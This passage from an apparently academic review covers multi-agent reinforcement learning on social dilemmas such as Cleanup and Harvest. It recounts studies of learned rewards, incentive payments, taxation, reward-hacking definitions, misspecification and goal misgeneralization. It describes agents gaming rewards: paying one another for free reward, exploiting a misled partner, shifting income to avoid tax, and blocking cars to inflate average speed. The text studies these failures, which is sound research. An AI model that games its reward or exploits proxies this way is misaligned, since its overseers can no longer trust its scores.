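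In their most detailed example from Cleanup, influence did help. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Agents at the river couldn't see the whole orchard, but they could tell from that agent's movements whether any apples had grown. In a simpler test, an agent could free another from a box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Influence-trained agents opened the box in 88% of episodes, and ordinary ones never did. The trapped agent could do very little until the box opened, so releasing it was an easy way to gain influence. The test shows that the reward works as designed, but it gave agents no harmful way to earn the same amount.

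In a second experiment, agents could send each other messages, and they earned influence rewards only for the effect of those messages. This removes much of the risk, because the listener is still rewarded for the apples it collects and can ignore a useless message. Agents that were influenced by messages more often also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues caution that their agents met repeatedly, so a misleading speaker would have lost its influence, which might not happen in a single encounter.

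A third version gave each agent a network for predicting the others' actions, so that it could estimate its own influence without access to their policies. The final group totals were:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
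| Influence with predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that they surpassed the earlier results. At least one version of their influence agents did so in each game, but no version did so in both, and the influence agents scored higher in only three of the six comparisons. Their totals also come from the best settings they found, with five runs each. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), in which agents reward one another, instead ranks inequity aversion above influence in Cleanup, with a score of about 250 after 160 million steps against 200 after 300 million. But that comparison uses the basic influence version, not the one that reached 392.

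A high total reward can also be misleading. Jaques and colleagues excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer agent picking made the trees easier to preserve and raised the total. They also trained each agent on its own reward plus a share of the others' rewards. This raised the total in both Harvest and Cleanup, but every Cleanup solution that scored more than 20 left at least one agent with no reward.

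A Utrecht University master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, is the closest thing to a published failure to reproduce the influence results. It combined curiosity with empowerment, the family of rewards to which influence belongs, and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome in Cleanup or Harvest. But it used untuned PPO instead of A3C, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without the extra rewards. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), the open-source version of both games, also shows results only for untuned PPO and describes A3C as untested. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the original finding, but it suggests that the benefit may depend on the learning algorithm.

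### A reward learned from group outcomes

The rewards based on guilt, envy and influence all began with a researcher's guess about which motive would help. Caftory and colleagues instead learned a reward from judgments about whole episodes of the commons game. Their agents never train on the game's own reward for apples. They all share one neural network that takes an agent's observation and action and outputs the reward for that step.

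Training alternates between the agents and this network. The agents play some episodes, and a program scores each one with a social outcome metric such as efficiency. The network then learns to predict which of two episodes scored higher. If its rewards add up to $s_x$ over episode x and $s_y$ over episode y, the predicted probability that x is better is

$$P(x\succ y)=\frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}.$$

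Totals of 12 and 10, for example, give a probability of 88%. Training raises the rewards for behaviour common in better episodes and lowers them for behaviour common in worse ones, giving more weight to pairs whose scores differ widely. The agents then train on the updated rewards and play again.

Caftory and colleagues compared two ways of adding up the rewards. The Joint-Episode version sums them over all the agents. The Local-Trajectory version compares one agent's record from each episode and labels that record by how the agent's whole group was judged, so a careful picker in a careless group counts as a bad example.

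The Joint-Episode network learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no others around it than for eating one with apples on all four sides, although nobody had programmed the growth rule into it. The Local-Trajectory network made no such distinction, yet its agents also escaped the depletion phase and did about as well on the social metrics. The distinction is sensible, but evidently the agents could preserve the trees without it. It isn't clear what in the Local-Trajectory reward led them to do so.

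Both versions did better than the PPO agents rewarded for their own apples, and those agents never recovered. Agents trained on the same apple reward with DQN, an older algorithm, went through the three phases that Perolat and colleagues found in 2017, including the recovery, but needed many more steps. The reward and the conflict between agents were the same for both algorithms, so neither alone can explain why only the DQN agents recovered.

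Caftory and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the agents' memory. PPO learns from recent play, so once every agent is greedy, it trains only on the results of greed. DQN also learns from stored experience, which may include episodes from before the collapse. Their reward network also stores past episodes. The improvement over PPO could therefore come from the new reward, the older episodes, or both. Training the network only on recent episodes would help separate the two effects.

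Even when the reward is learned, the designer still has to choose a good measure. Equality steadily fell when the Local-Trajectory version trained for efficiency alone, but stayed high when it trained for efficiency multiplied by equality. A designer who asked only for sustainability could get a group that eats very few apples very late, since that metric ignores the size of the harvest. Caftory and colleagues guard against this by combining their other goals with efficiency. They call the method a proof of concept, since they tested it in one game and used exact scores instead of inconsistent human judgments.

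### Reputation and fairness without shared scores

People can't see one another's rewards either, but they can often see who is doing the work. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of five people played Cleanup. They kept the river clean when they could identify each other and follow each player's contributions, but failed to when everyone was anonymous.

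The researchers reproduced this difference with agents that received a penalty for cleaning less than the group's average and a smaller one for cleaning more. Both the people and the agents took turns, although they could have divided the river into territories. A guilt penalty doesn't depend on identifying anyone, so it would probably not reproduce the effect of anonymity. This reputation reward is still a proxy, because it counts cleaning instead of apples. If nobody cleans, nobody is below average and the penalty is zero.

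The 2025 study also cites a 2019 experiment in which evolution set the strength of agents' social motives. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended only on each agent's own reward, but they could evolve when group members' success was linked. This result fits the finding that guilty agents are easy to exploit.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, kept the inequality penalty but hid the other agents' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them experience. If eating an apple is worth 1 to the agent, it credits a neighbour with 1 for eating one. This method works best when all agents have the same reward function. It also needs varied experience, because an agent that only cleans may stop seeing apple rewards. The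 researchers therefore had each agent keep practising its predictions on past rewards.

The traces count only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than it is if it is about to eat the apples that its work produced. To address this, one version of the method adds an estimate of each agent's future reward to its past reward.

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards had the highest total, but nearly all of the extra went to a single agent. Mohamed and colleagues also reported the lowest individual return, because the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. In a further test, they gave agents a record of everyone's estimated earnings across episodes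 and made an agent's gains count for less if it had been ahead. Agents then shared the work in Escape Room, a game in which some must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave, instead of always leaving it to the same agents.

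## Agents that pay, fine or tax one another

In some experiments, researchers write guilt, envy or reputation into an agent's reward before training. In others, part of the reward comes from another learner, which can steer the agent by paying, fining or taxing it. The agent may find ways to collect the payment or avoid the tax without adopting the behavior these were meant to encourage.

Payments could in principle solve the five-agent orchard. With two cleaners, each cleaner would gain 20 apples by switching to picking, and each of the three pickers has 40. If every picker gives 7 apples to each cleaner, the cleaners end up with 21 and the pickers with 26, and no agent gains by switching roles. Learning to pay is difficult because a picker that stops paying is 14 apples better off at first, and its own harvest falls from 40 to 20 only after a cleaner stops cleaning.

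### Why a "give reward" action fails

The simplest design adds an action for giving reward to another agent and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup tested this design, which they called "gifting", in 2020 and found that it improved cooperation in some phases of training. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues explain why it is unreliable. An ordinary agent learns which actions raise its reward within an episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, often over many episodes. The giver may therefore see only its own loss of reward.

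The two-player version of Escape Room illustrates the problem. An agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. The best total is 9, but neither agent has an incentive to pull the lever. If the agent that leaves paid the other 2 points, the lever-puller would end up 1 point ahead and the agent that leaves would keep 8.

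In a version where only one agent could leave and pay, adding the give-reward action to an ordinary learner did not help. The researchers then built an agent that kept its payments fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and learned only from the average result. This agent improved slowly, which is good evidence that the delay between a payment and its effect on the recipient was a large part of the problem.

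### Learning from the recipient's learning

Their own agent has two separate parts, a policy that chooses its actions and an incentive function that decides how much to pay each of the others. Training repeats a cycle. The agents play an episode, and each updates its policy using its reward from the game plus the payments it received. They play again with the new policies. Each payer *i* then adjusts the settings $\eta^i$ of its incentive function to increase

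$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r^{\,i}_t\right]-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\,\lVert p^{\,i}_t\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the payer's own return from the game in the second episode, after the recipients have learned from its payments. The second is a charge for the payments $p^i_t$ it made to all the others in the first. To find out which way to adjust, the payer multiplies two effects for each recipient *j*, whose updated policy has settings $\hat\theta^j$:

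$$\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i .$$

The first factor is how the payments change the recipient's policy, and the second is how that policy changes the payer's return, $J^i$. This requires access to the recipient's policy, or a model of it learned by watching the recipient act. Agents that built such models also solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

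The weight α on the charge is hard to set. If it is too large, payments shrink to zero before either side has learned what effect the payments have. With no charge, agents may make useless payments. In Cleanup the weight was 0.0001, so giving a reward of 1 counted against the payer as a ten-thousandth of an apple. This is closer to creating new reward than to handing over apples, as in the orchard example. The comparison agents with a give-reward action lost as much as they gave, which put them at a disadvantage in addition to the delay.

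In 20 runs of Escape Room, the agents with incentive functions came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 with two players and 8 with three. Ordinary agents stayed put or rushed to the closed door. Agents with a give-reward action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely from run to run.

### Paying for one's own benefit

The incentive function learns to benefit the payer, which isn't always good for the group. Yang and colleagues also tested it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting therefore always scores 1 better than cooperating, so a learner moves towards cooperation only if it is paid over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. Two paying agents settled on mutual cooperation, with a joint score near −2. When one paying agent met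 an ordinary learner, the learner cooperated, the payer defected, and the joint score was near −3.

Payments in that game did not come out of the payer's own points. If they had, the payer would have lost slightly more than 1, which is no better than cooperating.

In the one-sided version of Escape Room, the agent at the lever kept pulling it even though its average reward, including payments, was below zero. By then it was exploring less and had a strong tendency to pull, so the payer could offer less than the 1 point it lost by pulling. The payer was exploiting an agent that had misread its own reward and would have earned more by standing still. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing agents from using incentives to exploit others is an open problem.

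### What the payments rewarded in Cleanup

The Cleanup experiments used two agents, small maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, and episodes of 50 steps. Over five runs, the paying agents collected significantly more apples than ordinary or guilty agents and approached the score of a single controller trained on the joint reward. One paying agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Ordinary agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. The comparison with guilty agents is weaker evidence, because guilt works best when several agents already cooperate, and these groups had only two.

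The cleaner earned a high reward but collected few apples. A designer who had built it to collect apples would find that it had learned to help another agent harvest them instead.

To test what the harvester was paying for, Yang and colleagues paired it with three scripted agents at different points in training. One moved around the river without cleaning, one removed waste, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester paid significantly more for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000, it was also paying for misses. They suggest that its real partner had by then learned to clean reliably, so the harvester may have forgotten how to tell successful cleaning from misses.

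The design made this mistake easy because the incentive function received a direct signal showing which agents had fired the cleaning beam, but could detect whether any waste had disappeared only from the image. Payments for misses resemble the fixed cleaning bonus, although no designer chose them. The experiment shows that the harvester would pay for useless firing, but it doesn't show that any learning agent took advantage of this. The researchers expect more exploration to keep the payments accurate, at the risk of agents sometimes abandoning useful work.

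### Free-riding on those who pay

With more than two agents, paying for cleaning becomes a public good itself, because every picker benefits when somebody pays the cleaners but would prefer another picker to do it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, call this a second-order social dilemma and begin with a one-step game for ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a pot, which all participants share equally. When all ten take part, a contributor gets back only 0.3 from its own contribution, so defecting saves it 0.7. A punisher also contributes, and pays a further 0.35 per defector to take 2 from each.

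One punisher makes defecting unprofitable. But with three defectors, the punisher earns 1.05 less than a contributor that doesn't punish. Punishers therefore die out, defecting becomes profitable again, and cooperation collapses from every starting mixture. Cooperation could survive when punishers also fined contributors that failed to punish, but only one of three plotted training runs reached cooperation.

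Dong and colleagues propose a different remedy based on homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. Agents that behave alike in the game learn to reward and punish alike. In the one-step game, punishers and non-punishing contributors both contribute, so agents of the less common type switch to the other with a probability of 0.2. This makes cooperation stable when enough agents already punish. When few do, it turns punishers into contributors that don't punish, so homophily, like guilt, can sustain cooperation but not start it.

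In Cleanup and Harvest, agents were trained to reward or punish each other. In Cleanup with five agents, some began to pay cleaners after about 2 million steps, while others benefited without paying, and the group's return rose and fell. With the pressure to conform, the return became stable after about 3.9 million steps, with three agents picking apples and paying and two cleaning. Without that pressure, the agents did worse than every comparison method in groups of five and ten. The agents from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* learned quickly in groups of three but did less well in larger ones.

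A further experiment by Dong and colleagues shows how agents can exploit payments to collect reward. The payer lost only a tenth of what the recipient gained. The researchers normally ignored the payments an agent received when training its decisions about whom to pay. When they counted those payments, agents paid one another excessively whatever was happening in the game, and the apple harvest fell in every environment.

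Suppose five agents each give 1 to each of the other four at every step. Each agent receives 4 and pays 0.4, so it makes a profit of 3.6 per step without collecting any apples. As with the boat circling the lagoon, the reward never runs out, but here the agents supply it to each other. The group would make no profit this way if each payment cost the giver as much as the recipient received. The 2020 incentive functions avoid the same problem because they are trained only on the payer's reward from the game.

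### Pointless rules that help

Another way to avoid the second-order problem is to make punishing profitable. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using a game where eight agents forage for berries of 24 types, worth 4 points each. One type is poisonous, but an agent that eats it keeps earning 4 points per berry for 100 steps before dropping to 1.

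Under the useful rule, eating the poisonous berry marks an agent with a colour that only the other agents can see. An agent that fires a beam at another loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The envy-driven fines in Harvest, by contrast, earned the shooter no points. Two agents can't gain points overall by taking turns to break the rule and fine each other, because each fine lowers their combined score by 20.

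Without any rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the useful rule, they first became better at punishing marked agents, and then began to avoid the berry that got them marked. Agents that also had a "silly rule" against a second, harmless berry avoided the poison better and eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only one forbidden type. Some populations with just the useful rule relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, whereas those with both rules continued to punish accurately.

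Köster and colleagues attribute this to more violations early in training, which gave the agents more chances to learn how to punish and what happens to rule-breakers. The advantage also tended to grow with more players, more berry types or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though not steadily. But enforcing a pointless rule is wasteful, and the group's total reward was higher only in the middle of training. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, the difference was statistically significant in two.

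The rule against eating the poisonous berry solved a credit assignment problem, because the fine came immediately while the harm came later. But an agent that avoids both berries may have learned only to avoid fines. If enforcement stopped, it would have no obvious reason to treat the poisonous berry differently from the harmless one. The game also set the rules and marked the offenders, so the agents had to learn to enforce the rules but didn't have to work out which behaviour to punish.

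### Moving income to avoid tax

With taxes, a single learner can change the other agents' rewards. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to set income tax for four agents that gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The agents earn between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house, depending on their skill. Each agent's reward is the change in its utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour. Each extra coin adds less utility than the one before.

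An episode of 1,000 steps has ten tax periods. At the start of each, the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and at the end it shares the revenue equally. An agent with income $z_i$ keeps

$$z_i-T(z_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}T(z_j),$$

where T is the tax schedule and N the number of agents. The planner's reward is the change in equality multiplied by productivity, the total number of coins. High taxes make incomes more equal but discourage work, so neither free markets nor complete redistribution need give the best score.

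The agents learned to vary their incomes between periods to reduce their tax. A later version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2021), specifies that high earners did this by moving their labour. In a hypothetical example of how this can reduce tax, an agent earns 200 coins over two periods, and the tax rate changes once its income in a period passes 50.

| Income in the two periods | Tax at 60%, then 20% above 50 | Tax at 20%, then 60% above 50 |
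|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 and 0 | 60 | 100 |

When higher brackets have lower rates, the agent saves 20 coins in tax by earning everything in one period. The revenue is redistributed among four agents, so each receives 5 coins less, and the agent still gains 15 overall. When rates rise with income, it does better to spread its earnings evenly.

The loophole exists because the planner's score counts coins over the whole episode, while the tax applies to each period separately. Two agents with the same total earnings can therefore pay different amounts of tax. The agents are maximizing their own reward, but for the planner, income in a period is a proxy for how well off an agent is, and the agents have learned to make it a poor one.

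Zheng and colleagues report that, even with income shifting, the learned tax policy improved the balance of equality and productivity by 16% over a leading formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner trained alongside the agents, so it could adjust to their tactics as they adapted to its taxes. In experiments with paid human participants, the learned policy did about as well as the Saez formula on this measure.

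### Learning how to divide a shared pool

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, also trained a planner, but theirs divides common resources. Each player has a pool, which it shares with its neighbours in a network. Cooperators put resources into their own pool and their neighbours' pools. The resources in each pool grow, up to a limit, and the planner divides them among the pool's members.

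Dividing each pool equally among its members drove cooperation almost to zero. Suppose every player has four neighbours and a cooperator puts 1 unit into each of its five pools. If the pools grow at rate r, the cooperator gets back a total of 1 + r units from its own contributions, because the other four members of each pool receive four-fifths of it. The cooperator recovers more than the 5 units it put in only if the pools grow by more than 400%.

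Division in proportion to contributions removes this incentive to free-ride, but cooperation still reached only about 0.5, and the Gini coefficient was high at about 0.65. The rules of the game suggest that some players had too few units to cooperate. A player with four neighbours needs at least 5 units to do so. With fewer, it contributes and receives nothing, but its running costs continue. Oin and colleagues call this a poverty trap. A trapped player looks like a free-rider but cannot contribute, so stronger incentives cannot help it.

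On networks where a few players have many connections, the learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 1 with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The researchers turned its behaviour into a simpler rule that achieves nearly the same result. The rule protects players with few connections from poverty, rewards contributions from those in the middle, and redistributes resources away from the best-connected players.

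This is good evidence that a planner can steer a population by how it shares resources, but it is a much weaker test of whether the population can game the planner, because the players only choose whether to cooperate, and they do so by imitating others that earn more. They can't do anything like moving income from one tax period to another.

### How optimisers defeat one another

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five classes of failure that agents can cause one another when they pursue a goal by optimising a metric that stands in for it, as a proxy reward does. He defines such a failure as one in which an agent that could do well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. He traces all five classes to agents' incomplete models of one another, and says payments between agents can create or magnify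 any of them.

| Class | What happens | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents' combined actions push a system to a point where their metrics no longer track their goals | Agents that flood one another with payments, in Dong and colleagues |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Ordinary agents that clean and then compete for apples, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* |
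| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits gaps in another's model | Income shifting, in Zheng and colleagues |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false or selected evidence | None |
| Goal co-option | One agent changes another's reward, data or output | Paying agents, in part |

Manheim uses a threshold to illustrate accidental steering. Each agent increases its own variable, which helps everyone until the sum crosses a limit and then harms everyone. His example is overfishing, where each group sees only its local catch while the whole fish population nears collapse. The bare trees in Harvest fit this model better than any of the experiments with payments do.

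One of Manheim's examples of manipulating a regulator closely resembles income shifting. In an electricity market that sets prices by a known method, the owner of a power plant can time its maintenance to move the price, as Enron did. But the agents in the tax experiment were only trying to keep more coins, and the planner still did better than the Saez formula. By Manheim's definition, income shifting is a failure only to the extent that it lowered the planner's own score.

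A cleaner that fired at clean water to collect a payment would be spoofing, but only a scripted agent did this. Incentive functions partly match goal co-option, because they change another agent's reward, and the lever-puller ended up worse off as a result. However, the payer used a channel that the researchers had provided, and it could add to the recipient's reward but not rewrite it. No agent in these experiments took control of the system that computes another's reward.

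## Telling an exploited reward from a misread one (2021 to 2022)

Until the early 2020s, researchers mostly judged case by case whether an agent had exploited its reward. They then made the question more precise in two ways. Some defined when training on a proxy reward can go wrong, and others trained agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy π. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

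$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A change that raises one return but leaves the other unchanged doesn't count.

Their example is a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a true value to the owner and a proxy value that the robot receives for cleaning it.

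| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Skipping a paid room loses at least as much as the kitchen adds |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 in true value |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but lose by 2.5 to 3 in true value |

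The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy in the first row is no longer safe. A policy of always cleaning the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and true value. A policy of cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true value, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

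Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, one that can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with weights set by the reward. Unless the two rewards' weights agree, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, though useful unhackable proxies do exist for any finite set of policies.

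This standard is very strict, because two rewards fail it if they disagree on any pair of policies, even if training would never lead from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues argue that the strictness is justified because nobody can reliably predict the path that training takes. They conclude that a reward learned from data is better used as an aid to training than as a specification to optimise, but admit that their cautious definition weakens the conclusion.

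### Whose return is the true one

Suppose the designer of the five-agent orchard wants apples but uses the amount of waste removed as a proxy. The proxy is hackable because going from two cleaners to three removes more waste but cuts the harvest from 120 apples to 80. From zero cleaners to two, waste removed and apples picked rise together, so a designer who checked only that range would think the proxy was sound.

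The earlier cleaning bonus of 30 is hackable too, even though it led the agents to the best harvest. With the bonus included, five cleaners earn a total of 150 and pick nothing, while a group with one cleaner earns 110 and picks 80 apples. A group with two cleaners still earns the highest total, 180, and picks 120 apples, so an agent that maximised the total would do what the designer wanted.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that treats these two cases differently. It compares a trained policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy, and a proxy is hackable if its best policy does this. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under the base policy, but the orchard is too simple to test this requirement. *Repairing Reward Functions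 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than the 2022 one. Judged on true return alone, the bonus of 30 is not hackable, because no base policy can beat 120 apples. Waste removed is hackable relative to any base policy that picks an apple, since it is highest when all five agents clean, which leaves no one to pick apples.

The 2022 definition has one agent and one true return, so applying it to a group requires choosing whose return is the true one. If it is the group's total, adding a third cleaner is hacking. If it is the harvest of one agent that always picks, adding a third cleaner is not hacking, because more cleaning by the others never reduces that harvest. The agent gets 0, 20, 40, 40 and 40 apples as the number of cleaners rises from zero to four. If the true return is that of the worst-off agent, it is zero whatever the group does,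 so every proxy is unhackable and the label is uninformative.

The same choice determines whether free-riding counts as reward hacking. An agent's own apples are a hackable proxy for the group's total, because a cleaner that leaves the river can gain apples while the total falls. But if the designer wants each agent to gather as many apples as it can, the training reward and the true reward are identical, and hacking is impossible. The definition therefore can't settle the earlier dispute about the 2017 experiments.

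### More capable agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether better agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related one, and one measured the right thing in only part of the road network. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

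The true return fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly once networks passed a certain size, because the larger networks had learned to behave differently.

One abrupt fall occurred on a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Large networks stopped those cars on the slip road. Suppose 21 cars all travel at 27 metres per second after a merge. If one car stays parked instead and the other 20 travel at 30, the average speed rises to about 28.6, but the passengers in the parked car never arrive.

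Checking beforehand that a proxy tracks the true reward is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and when the proxy reward peaked. Most of the correlations were strongly positive, including in cases where agents later hacked the reward.

The count of five depends on how one measures capability. For a Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, Pan and colleagues found no fall in the true return as networks grew. But when they trained an agent for longer on a proxy with the same flaw, the true return rose and then fell. The count also depends on what one takes the true reward to be. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, which the proxy rewarded. A doctor who cared mainly about risk would not call this a failure. Pan and colleagues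 do, because they took the true reward to be the patient's expected cost, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, and the safer treatment used more insulin.

Harm that grows with capability is not by itself a sign of a flawed reward. In Gathering, larger networks also made agents more aggressive, even though the reward was what the researchers intended.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking without access to the true reward, by measuring how much a policy's choices differed from a trusted policy's. Each of the three detectors they report performed close to chance on at least one task, though the best results on other tasks were good.

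### Keys that open nothing

An agent can also fail when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys, and opening a chest uses up one key. It gets a reward for opening a chest but none for picking up a key.

During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and finding keys was the hard part. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent usually went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, in a corner of the screen.

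The detour reduces the agent's reward even when it eventually opens every chest. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened 100 steps late is worth about 10% less. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower average return in the test mazes than in training. That difference is weaker evidence than the agent's behaviour, because keys limit the score in one kind of maze and chests limit it in the other, so the best possible scores may differ.

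They suggest that the agent learned to value keys because keys are easier to learn from. It comes across keys more often than it opens chests, and in training each key led to a reward. The agent acquired this proxy by itself, as the designer never rewarded it for collecting keys.

More varied training can prevent this kind of error. In CoinRun, another of their games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right. When they moved the coin after training, the agent generally ran past it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

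A further CoinRun test suggests that an agent may not learn a single goal. The training method uses one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, and the two parts misread the reward in different ways. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall.

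An agent that fails in a new situation may have learned the wrong goal, or it may just have stopped acting competently. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. They tested this on scripted paths in a small grid. An efficient path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds and doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents.

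### Shields and trees

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that doesn't require such a calculation. In the new situation, the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well, but it must behave as though it were pursuing something else. The agent doesn't need to represent a goal internally.

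In one game, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which bring no reward but destroy any monster that hits them. An agent trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so it learned to gather shields. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields instead of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

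Their second game is close to Harvest. A single agent gets a reward for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. When none are left, they still grow back, but very slowly. The world never resets, so the effects of the agent's actions carry forward. To speed up the experiment, the researchers ran the agent in 256 separate copies of this world at once.

At first, the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. While trees were that plentiful, getting better at chopping always brought more reward, so the agent's experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop at a rate the forest can sustain". It kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and cut down every tree in most of the 256 worlds. It learned to leave scarce trees alone only after a long period of almost no reward. By the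 end, it chopped readily only when seven or more trees were standing, and the worlds usually held between six and nine. In other runs, where a forest with no trees left could not regrow, the agent still cut down the last tree and could never recover.

The reward curve rises, collapses and recovers, much as it did among the twelve agents in Harvest, but here no rival could take a spared tree. From the curve alone, a researcher could not tell whether conflict or a misread reward had emptied the land. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent had avoided such a collapse, possibly because its trees came back at the start of every episode.

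It is debatable whether the agent learned a wrong goal or just hadn't finished learning. Shah and colleagues treat the agent's whole past as its training and the next moment as the test, so any mistake that a learner makes in an unfamiliar situation and later corrects could look like goal misgeneralization. Two facts support their reading. The agent was already skilled when it did the damage, and it later learned restraint from the same reward, so the reward wasn't at fault. But their definition requires that the agent could quickly be tuned to do the right thing, and this agent took a long time to recover. The delay may be due more to the bare forest, which gave the agent almost nothing to learn from, than to the agent itself.

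### Unfamiliar partners

Changing an agent's companion, like changing the map, can reveal that the agent has learned the wrong goal. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the bot just as skilfully, although it could observe its own rewards, and collected so many penalties that it scored lower than it would have by standing still.

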